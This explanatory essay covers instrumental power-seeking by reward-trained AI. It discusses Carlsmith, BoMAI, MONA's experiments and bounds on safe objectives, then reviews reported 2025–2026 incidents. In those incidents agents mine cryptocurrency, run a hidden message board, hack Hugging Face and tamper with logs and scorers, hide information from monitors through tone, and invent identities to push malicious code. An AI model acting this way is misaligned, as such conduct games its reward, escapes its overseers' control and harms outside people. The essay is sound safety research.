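Arguments like Bostrom's say that resources "promote" an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that they need an account of what promoting a goal is. This is a hard philosophical question for agents in general, but it has a simple answer for a reward maximiser, because an action promotes the agent's goal if it raises expected total reward. This is why the detour example gives definite and testable answers.

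### When success is uncertain

The philosophers above mostly ask what an agent we know little about would do. Carlsmith instead asks what must be true of a particular system before its power-seeking becomes a serious worry. The 2025 version of his framework sorts these conditions into three groups.

The first condition is agency. The system must make plans, judge them by some criteria and act on them coherently, and it must understand the world well enough to see what power would do for it. The second condition is motivation. The system must care about the consequences of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and use it. The third condition is opportunity. Given the system's actual options, a plan to seek power must look better to it than the best alternative.

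Carlsmith thinks older arguments took the third group for granted. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* says they relied heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and by many different paths. Taylor (2026) reports in *Misguided power-seeking* that Carlsmith's later work distinguishes easy power-seeking, where a plan is very likely to succeed if the AI tries it, from non-easy power-seeking.

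If failure ends all reward, the detour is not worthwhile at any horizon unless success multiplies the reward per step by a factor g greater than 1/p, where p is the probability of success. When p is 0.95, a gain of just over 5 per cent is enough. When p is 0.6, the gain must be more than two-thirds, and when p is 0.4, the reward must be more than two and a half times as large. An agent that gains only a little from power will therefore seek it when success is nearly certain, but not when success is doubtful.

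The earlier example covered a program that loses everything if it fails and one that simply returns to direct work. Suppose, more generally, that after a failed attempt the program earns f per step. With a long enough horizon, the detour wins when

pg + (1 − p)f > 1.

If a program's normal reward is 1 and an attempt to gain influence has a 0.4 probability of bringing a reward of 2, the attempt raises its expected reward only if it would keep more than one-third of its normal reward after getting caught. The program should therefore try if it expects to keep half, but not if it expects to keep a quarter.

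Operators can also raise the reward for direct work. If the detour succeeds with probability 0.6 and failure yields nothing, its expected reward is 1.2 per step. If direct work yielded 1.3 per step, the detour would not be worthwhile over any horizon. An AI with a good alternative to seeking power is therefore less dangerous than an otherwise identical one without it. This protection fails when power-seeking is easy and the gain is large, because the operators would have to offer nearly as much as the AI could take.

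Scruples also restrain a system less when it has many paths to power. A program that refuses to lie to its managers might still get the budget by persuading a supplier to change a contract, and one that refuses to do that might find a gap in the accounting software. If there were only one path, a single scruple could be enough to stop it. Thorstad's observation that agents have other values is therefore more reassuring about weak systems than about systems with many options.

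### Power-seeking that serves no goal

Carlsmith's opportunity condition assumes that the system judges its chances reasonably well, or at least judges them. In November 2026, Taylor argued that a system might seek power without judging its chances. A language model learns to play characters from its training text, and some of them are ambitious. Reinforcement learning might also strengthen a habit of acquiring access or control until the model does so even when it serves no purpose.

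Taylor combines this with the fact that current models have very uneven abilities. A model can be excellent at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as breaking into a system, and still be a poor judge of whether the break-in would help a wider plan. It might competently carry out every dangerous step of a plan that had no chance of succeeding. This could happen before any AI was capable enough to have good reason to attempt a takeover, so Taylor expects an early period of danger that standard arguments overlook.

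The detour example already allowed for a program that estimates its chance of success at 0.6 when it is really 0.4. Such a program would stop if someone corrected its estimate. Taylor's model might not, because the estimate was never its reason for acting, so making takeovers less likely to succeed would not deter it. Taylor instead recommends focusing more on controlling a system's options, for instance by restricting what it can reach. This would work against either kind of system.

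Taylor illustrates the idea with three scenarios, which can show that it is possible but not how often it would happen. A model that acts without a workable plan should also be easier to catch than one that waits for a good opportunity. But even without a feasible plan for world domination, it could do serious harm before anyone caught it, for example by attacking a hospital's computers.

### Which premises the objections weaken

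None of these critics disputes premises 1 and 2 of the six-step argument, that reward depends on more of the world than the task and that some available actions could raise reward. Nor do they dispute premise 3, that gaining influence usually requires some sacrifice first, or that a longer horizon gives later benefits more weight. Gallow, Thorstad and Carlsmith use premise 3 themselves when they stress those sacrifices.

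The objections most weaken premise 5, that a capable reward maximiser seeks influence when this brings more reward than direct work. Carlsmith's framework leaves the premise true but shows that its condition may often not be met, because success is unlikely, failure would be very bad for the system, or the alternative is good. Thorstad's objection about other values doesn't apply to a pure reward maximiser. It is a reason to doubt that trained systems will be pure reward maximisers, which Turner doubts on other grounds, and it weakens any step from seeking some influence to disempowering humanity.

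Gallow's random draw does not undermine premise 5, because it assumes that the values an agent assigns to different worlds are independent, whereas a reward maximiser values any two worlds with the same reward equally. Gallow and Tarsney do weaken the extension of the argument to agents whose goals we don't know. Arepo's objection applies to the same extension, since the six steps don't need the general concept of convergence.

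Taylor drops the assumptions that the system maximises reward and has a long horizon, but still concludes that it will seek influence beyond its task. If Taylor is right, refuting premise 4 or 5 for a particular system would remove one reason to expect this behaviour but would not show that the system is safe.

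## Shorter horizons and weaker optimisation as remedies, 2019 to 2026

Developers can do little to stop a system's reward from depending on more of the world than its task covers. They have more control over how far ahead the system optimises, because they choose the discount factor and the length of each episode. If a long horizon creates the pressure to seek influence beyond the task, shortening it should remove that pressure.

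*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, describes an advantage and a drawback of myopic agents. Such an agent has no incentive to accept a loss now for a gain later, but the user has to work out which present actions lead to good results in the end. The user's foresight therefore limits what the agent can achieve.

### An agent in a sealed room

BoMAI, the Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, avoids part of this drawback. Although it is called myopic, its episodes can last for many steps, and it counts every reward in the current episode equally. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter limit what it can affect before the episode ends.

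BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection, and no information can leave the room while the door is shut. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0.

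Suppose BoMAI found a way to persuade the operator to put a warehouse's purchasing budget under its control. The operator would have to leave the room to do so, and by then all the rewards BoMAI was trying to maximise would be fixed. In the example of the 50-step detour, this means the reward per step after the detour is 0, so taking the detour earns less than skipping it, however long the episode lasts.

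BoMAI can still gain by influencing anything inside the room, including the operator, so it has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter consider this more a nuisance than a danger, since operators who discover a bad answer can ask in the next episode for the best arguments against a new answer. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it received a high reward, but it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

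That reply works if the operator knows about the threat. But an operator could also leave with a false belief that helped BoMAI score well, and then act on it. BoMAI would have no reason to seek or prevent the resulting harm.

### What the theorems guarantee

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from the episode, with a maximum of 1.

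The first theorem limits how often BoMAI needs the mentor. If the probability of a mentor-led episode is squared for each episode, the expected sum of the squares is finite. This is because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. A constant 1 per cent probability would violate the theorem, because every episode would add 0.0001 to the sum. A probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy it, because the squares add up to about 1.64. The mentor would then lead about 14 of the first million episodes on average, though the calls would never stop entirely.

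Two further theorems state that BoMAI learns to predict accurately the results of the mentor's actions and its own, which lets it plan at least as well as the mentor. With probability 1, for any margin, however small, its expected reward per episode eventually stays no more than that margin below the mentor's.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call this human-level intelligence. They expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, because it would draw every possible conclusion from what it observed, but this does not follow from the theorem. The theorems also assume that BoMAI's initial hypotheses include a true description of the world. To satisfy that assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no computer could do.

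### Why the agent needs a correct model of its situation

The sealed room makes outside influence useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI could still seek it if it believed otherwise. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the journal version of the work, point out that the rewards of a finished episode are stored in silicon, "a famously mutable substrate". As with the box and the camera, BoMAI's experience may fit equally well the hypothesis that its reward is the number the operator enters and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the computer's memory holds. If it believed the second, it could expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later altered the memory.

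The proposed solution makes BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict events during an episode. A hypothesis about tampering must model events outside the room before it can predict the episode's rewards. The correct hypothesis can model those events after the episode ends, when memory use is not penalised. If each extra memory cell halves a hypothesis's initial probability, one that needs 20 more cells starts out about a million times less likely.

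According to the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as this penalty becomes more severe. A harmless hypothesis is one in which the agent's actions can't affect the current episode's rewards through the outside world.

The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, the 2019 paper reports that agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. This makes the assumption a little more plausible but is far from a test of it.

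Because the result holds only "eventually", it also leaves an early period that no theorem covers. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it.

### Doubts about myopia and its alternatives

In their 2022 paper on the box and the camera, Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches to keeping agents from controlling their own reward and raise concerns about each. The approaches are myopia; imitation learning, in which a system copies what a person would do; quantilisation, in which it picks at random from among the better options instead of taking the best; risk aversion; and inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers what people want from how they behave.

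Combining a short horizon with imitation of people does not necessarily make a system safe. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical agent that looks only at the present step and tries to imitate people. It sees someone buying paperclips, concludes that people acquire paperclips, and turns the universe into them. The agent fails because it misunderstands what it is copying, not because it has a hidden long-term plan, and the post notes that a short horizon does not improve its understanding. According to the post, myopia should discourage deception, which usually means giving up reward now for more later, but does not necessarily rule it out.

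A developer may also fail to produce the myopia they intended, as happened with some of Krueger and colleagues' learners.

Quantilisation picks at random from the top-scoring few per cent of a set of ordinary options. Developers must choose the set and the cutoff, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that both are hard to choose well. If the set includes harmful options that score highly, quantilisation will sometimes select them.

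### Judging each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind that includes Rohin Shah, propose moving the foresight from the agent to an overseer. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent on one step at a time. For each step, a person or another model estimates how useful the action will be later, and the agent receives that estimate as extra reward:

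ordinary training maximises: reward now + expected later rewards
MONA maximises: reward now + the overseer's approval now

Suppose the first step of the warehouse detour is to ask the finance office for a password. Ordinary training can make this request more likely because of the doubled reward that arrives 50 steps later, even if nobody understands how the request led to the reward. With MONA, the later reward does not affect how that step is trained. The request becomes more likely only if the overseer approves of it, so a manager who sees no reason for a routing program to have the password can stop the detour at the first step.

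Farquhar and colleagues confirm this with the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used. A MONA agent has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but none to control later ones. It can therefore still gain by making the overseer overrate the present step.

The MONA paper contrasts its method with training against a monitor. For example, an agent that must earn money with a computer might discover that it can send ransomware by email. If a scanner catches the malicious code, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code until the scanner misses it. MONA would not teach this, because compressing the code would not look useful to an overseer, even one who had never thought of the trick.

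### Three experiments with MONA

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first copy could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that were very easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because without that prompt it was already too good at these problems to learn much.

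Over ten runs of each method, the agents with ordinary training learned to cheat. They did better than the MONA agents on the tests they had written but worse on a separate set of good tests. Both groups received the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the later reward for passing.

In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend, seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

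Agents with ordinary training scored higher than they could have without knowing the applicant's nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. They had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When she was listed as English, with all other details unchanged, it wrote that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration". Swapping nationalities greatly reduced these agents' scores but hardly changed the MONA agents' scores.

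The team later saw the same hidden signalling without any pressure from a monitor, so penalties for mentioning nationality can't fully explain it. They suspect the model's ordinary safety training caused it.

The third experiment used a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for every other step. A camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in, but the agent can block the camera with the other box and then score with both. This small version of the warehouse detour takes a few extra steps and earns a second point. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the one-step MONA agent did not.

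Farquhar and colleagues also released results for neural networks trained on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in these results, networks given ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works when the cheat takes more than one step and the overseer has no reason to approve of the first. Each environment contained such a cheat by design, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. The experiments don't show whether an overseer could judge thousands of steps in a month-long project well enough for the agent to be useful.

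### When approval depends on results

An overseer who is unsure how useful a step will be might want to try it out. A further version of the loan experiment did this by giving the agent's summary to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision to determine approval. The agent learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy inadvertently used it. Cheating over several steps had returned, even though the agent was still optimising only one step.

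Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out. They describe a range of methods between the two, such as asking a prediction market how well the agent will do. But traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without saying why. At the far end of the range, an overseer who plays out the whole task and passes back the final reward has recreated ordinary training.

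Heath tested approval generated by trained models. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent could learn either the intended behaviour or how to hack.

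MONA also does not prevent an agent from gaming its reward within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could, in one step, write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough that an overseer can evaluate each one and none could do unacceptable damage alone. That may be easy for a chatbot's replies and much harder for a program that can transfer money.

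A shorter horizon also does not always produce safer or weaker behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues give an artificial example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A short-sighted agent could also carry out the first half of a long cheat because that half happened to score well. They add that a model might pursue a cheat that its reinforcement learning never encouraged if it had acquired the goal in some other way.

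### How much a safe objective has to specify

MONA has a person judge an agent's actions because scoring their results can go wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove that scoring results will nearly always go wrong once an agent is capable enough. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about.

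The designers have a true reward function, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. They can't write it down exactly, so they give the agent a proxy, a simpler reward function that contains some information about the true one. The agent knows how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. For example, a program that runs the software for an electricity grid has to minimise outages. Most outages happen when a safety system shuts something down, so the program relaxes the safety limits, then edits the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

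Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two reference values. The first is the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what the designers want. A robot with such a policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the true value that results when a very capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to the designers' wishes, perhaps by rearranging the world into something unrecognisable. They expect this second value to be close to 0 and much worse than the first.

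An outcome in this model is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might turn out to be in. Let a be the attainability of the easiest outcome to bring about, v the safety threshold, and b a baseline equal to the average value from pursuing an unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's performance reaches the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

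(1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that 1 outcome in 100 is safe, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. Divide the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which one, so the proxy has to deal with all of them. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the outcome it ranks highest must be safe in at least half the groups. The square brackets give the information needed per group to raise the chance of a safe choice from 1 per cent to 50 per cent:

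0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99)
≈ 2.82 − 0.49
= 2.33 bits.

For a million groups, that makes about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small photograph. If people supplied this information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would need to make at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice provides at most one bit. That is a lot of work, but a large company could pay for it. The bound becomes prohibitive only when attainability is much smaller. At one in a trillion, it rises to about 290 gigabytes, or 2.3 trillion choices.

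Changing the baseline has much less effect. Reducing it from 0.01 to one in a million multiplies the result by less than four. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might need to list millions or billions of such outcomes. With a threshold of 0.5, the term in square brackets reaches a terabyte only if the baseline is about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). That is conceivable if nearly every possible record is meaningless noise, but a designer can exclude noise without examining each record.

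### Whether outcomes are independent

The calculation assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the others. This is false when the outcomes are complete records of the future. For example, if a year in which the grid runs safely is good, it is still good if the log file has one more line.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which they group similar outcomes. All outcomes in a group share one value, which is independent of the other groups' values. The formula stays the same except that a becomes the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this may be no larger than the attainability of a single outcome, because similar outcomes may be possible or impossible together.

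How much the grouping helps depends on whether the outcomes in a group are possible independently of one another. Suppose that each group contains a million outcomes, that the results of the agent's actions are certain, and that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. If the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible, the group's attainability is also one in a million and the bound remains at 2.3 million bits. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is possible is about 63 per cent, and the bound drops to less than 4 bits.

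Many groups of records that people care about seem closer to the second case. "The power stayed on all year" covers a vast number of records, and a capable agent could surely bring about one of them. The theorem's lower bound is then too small to be informative, but that doesn't make a safe objective easy to write. The grid program's designers might in principle need only a few bits and still choose the wrong ones.

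The definition of catastrophe is also broad. With a threshold of 0.5, performance of 0.49 counts as catastrophic, though the outcome may be nothing like the rearranged world of the example. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces the bound for an attainability of one in a million to about 26 kilobytes. The theorem covers only objectives that designers fix before the agent starts learning about its environment, and it does not cover methods that score actions, such as imitation.

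### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Even if the proxy is badly flawed, an agent that optimises it weakly may do some good. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an agent that tries to raise the proxy reward but is penalised for departing from a default, which is a random choice among the best policies available without any knowledge of the world. A number λ (lambda) measures the optimisation pressure. When λ is 0 the agent follows the default, and as λ rises it gives more weight to the proxy and less to the penalty.

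Their theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that some proxy and some positive value of λ give a better expected result than the default, however few bits the designers can communicate. The only condition is that some of the default policies may turn out to be better than others.

Consider a made-up case with 1,000 possible plans, all equally likely by default. Of these, 500 are useful, with a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. Another 499 do nothing and get 0 on both. The last exploits a loophole, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of −1. The balance between proxy and penalty makes each plan's probability proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its proxy reward, which gives these averages:

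| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.96 | −0.96 |

Some pressure helps because useful plans are common and the loophole is rare, but too much makes selecting the loophole almost certain. The proxy reward rises throughout, so designers who could see only that column would have no reason to stop at 1.5. The theorem has the same limitation, since it proves that a suitable proxy and pressure exist but gives no method for finding them.

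Developers already weaken optimisation by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during reinforcement learning, or by stopping training early. Farquhar and colleagues object that the distance from the original behaviour has no direct connection to danger, and that it is hard to choose the strength of the penalty when nobody can detect the reward hacking.

The warehouse detour illustrates their point. Suppose the program loses 1 point for each unit of penalty, that direct work is its default and costs nothing, and that each of the 50 detour steps has a default probability of 1 in 100. The penalty for the whole detour is then 50 × ln(100), or about 230 points. The detour, if certain to succeed, now wins when

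2(H − 50) − 230 > H
H > 330,

compared with 100 steps without the penalty. But a language model that has read a great deal about budgets and managers might find such steps quite natural. If each had a default probability of 1 in 2, the penalty would be about 35 points, and a horizon of 135 steps would be enough. The plan is just as harmful in both cases. A fixed penalty also matters less as the horizon grows, like the fixed dislike of deception considered earlier.

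### The cost of giving up foresight

A short horizon can rule out investments that people would welcome as well as influence they would object to. Suppose the warehouse program could spend 50 steps installing a conveyor belt that its managers want, and that the belt would double the reward per step. The arithmetic is the same as for seizing the budget, so any horizon short enough to rule out the seizure also rules out the belt.

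BoMAI could recommend the conveyor belt, but its reward would not depend on anything that happened after the operator left. So it would propose whatever the operator found most convincing while in the room. A penalty for unusual behaviour would discourage installing a belt as well as the seizure if the program had never installed a belt before.

MONA can separate the two, because the managers would approve the first steps towards the belt and reject the first steps towards the budget. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as its overseer would if the approval for each action equals the total reward the overseer would earn after it. If the approval reflects the best possible continuation, the agent finds the best policy.

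No real overseer can provide that second kind of approval. In 2016, in a match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder. Nobody could have predicted how good it was, so an agent trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to learn it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when the reward may be faulty, a strange plan that scores well could be either a discovery or a reward hack, and an overseer who can't tell which has to reject both.

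In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because the models of the time could do only limited harm and better monitoring would usually be enough. They recommended it for future systems whose misbehaviour people could no longer reliably detect or correct, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. A developer that followed this advice would give up some performance just as its systems became most capable, while competitors could keep training on results.

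Marklund and colleagues want a method that reduces the risk without limiting capability. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works. The agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and its designers could monitor and correct it. The researchers have not proved that this approach would avoid catastrophe. It would also give the agent a continuing source of feedback to influence, like the one the chatbots had when they learned to manipulate their users.

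## What agents trained by reinforcement learning have done, 2025 and 2026

Since the end of 2025, developers and outside investigators have reported several cases in which language-model agents acted on computers and people that had nothing to do with their tasks. Such a case supports the argument about reward maximisers only if the action also helped the agent get a higher score. If the action's effects outlasted the episode, the agent may have been planning further ahead than its training rewarded. Alternatively, the agent may have copied behaviour from its training text or misread its instructions, or an intruder may have used the same machines.

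### The ROME coding agent

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud computing company, built a coding agent called ROME. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mostly about training methods, but it also describes an incident in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing calculations.

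The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection that could have given an outside computer a way into the network. It also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining.

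The agent clearly acted outside its task, but it is much less clear that doing so raised its score. *Let It Flow* reports that no prompt asked for the mining or the connection, and that the tasks required neither. It calls them "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization" (RL is reinforcement learning). This could mean that the agent sought coins as a means to some end, as the warehouse program seeks the purchasing budget. It could also mean only that the behaviour was a by-product of training an agent with tools. The paper does not connect the mining to reward, for instance by quoting the agent's reasoning or comparing scores with and without the mining.

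Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* nevertheless describes the mining as a way to achieve a high score. It also offers a simpler possibility, that ROME's training data included material about automated mining. ROME learned from code in about a million public software repositories, some of which may well contain mining programs. An agent that reproduced such code for no particular purpose would be an example of the aimless power-seeking that Taylor describes.

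The firewall's records match the agent's logs, so an independent intruder is unlikely, but the match doesn't rule out hidden instructions in something the agent read. Nobody outside the team has confirmed the account. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's questions for its article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

It is also uncertain which model did the mining. The passage comes from a part of the paper about collecting examples for later training, and stronger models, including Claude, produced some of ROME's training examples, so one of those models could have been responsible. But the passage refers to records from reinforcement learning, which suggests it was ROME.

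Coins and a connection to an outside computer could both be useful long after an episode ends, so the case closely resembles what the argument predicts. The paper says that the agent used the connection, but not what for, and does not report that the agent spent any coins. ROME is fairly good evidence that an agent can take resources nobody offered it, but poor evidence of its reasons for doing so.

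### An old wiki as a message board

The motive is easier to see in a case from May and June 2026. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on a German wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*).

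The agents had to look up facts on the web within a time limit. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes to answer the first question, waited more than 43 minutes, then had 65 seconds to answer a question it had not seen before. An agent that found the answer on the wiki did not have to search the web for it. The agents asked each other for answers, pooled their results and shared ways to get around their restrictions. Some impersonated the site's moderators, and some tried to predict which questions they would get.

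In this case, acting outside the task had an obvious use in completing it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, also attributes the answer-sharing to the time limit. However, the investigators could read only the agents' posts, not their private reasoning, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or only a test.

The posts lasted much longer than any one question. On 19 June, an agent noticed that an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The agent was trying to keep a resource that a person wanted to remove, much as Omohundro predicted. But an agent waiting 43 minutes for its next question would have a reason to keep the page for another hour, even if it did not care what happened to the wiki in July.

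### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs.

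About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

This is close to reward control, since the agents tried to change how the scorer judged their work. Once Cohen's imagined agent has fooled its camera, it tries to secure its reward for as long as it can. Greenblatt describes a narrower aim, which is to get the scorer to accept answers produced by cheating. An agent could have this aim without pursuing any reward after the evaluation.

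Misreading and copied text, the ordinary explanations, account poorly for this behaviour. A misreading is unlikely to have caused several days of organised work on deceiving a scorer, though it might explain one odd answer. Copied text could have supplied hacking techniques, but it does not explain why so many agents used them to target the same score.

The investigation was short and narrow in scope. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the METR staff members, Ajeya Cotra, had predicted in 2022 that training would favour models that act to win their graders' approval.

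Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. According to a timeline that Von Arx and colleagues compiled partly from OpenAI's report, agents had already begun communicating with each other inside the company on 12 May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert about unusual network activity to the evaluations, which they decided not to stop.

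OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The incident shows what one experimental model did in large numbers, but gives little idea of how often released models would do the same.

### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different kind of detour later that month. It had given agents a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which they had to search a simulated network for a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were off.

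AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

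According to AISI, the agent was trying to solve the challenge. The serious attempts failed and earned it no score, but they might have earned one if they had succeeded. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. That belief matters a great deal in the warehouse detour calculation, because if direct work earns nothing and failure carries no penalty, any detour with some chance of success is worthwhile as long as there is time to complete it.

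The faulty prompt is therefore a good explanation of some of the behaviour and fits the argument. But it is incomplete, because agents also behaved this way in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. AISI cannot say when they understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the situation was part of a fictional test.

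One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. An agent that cared only about the score of its own run would gain nothing from helping a later one. This agent may have expected help in return, treated all the runs as one project, or picked up the habit from programmers, who often leave notes for whoever works on the code next. In any of these cases, agents with short episodes could accumulate influence over a longer period, since each would start with what the last one left behind.

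### Claude on live networks and websites

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, all from cybersecurity tests by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package. This required an email account, which required a phone number, which required money. Claude tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package on PyPI, the public site where most users of the programming language Python get their software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

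This is a clearer example of an instrumental goal than ROME's mining, because each thing Claude sought helped it take the next step. It also shows how limited such a goal can be, since Claude looked for enough money to buy a phone number and stopped once it had a free alternative. An agent seeking resources for any future purpose would have had a reason to continue.

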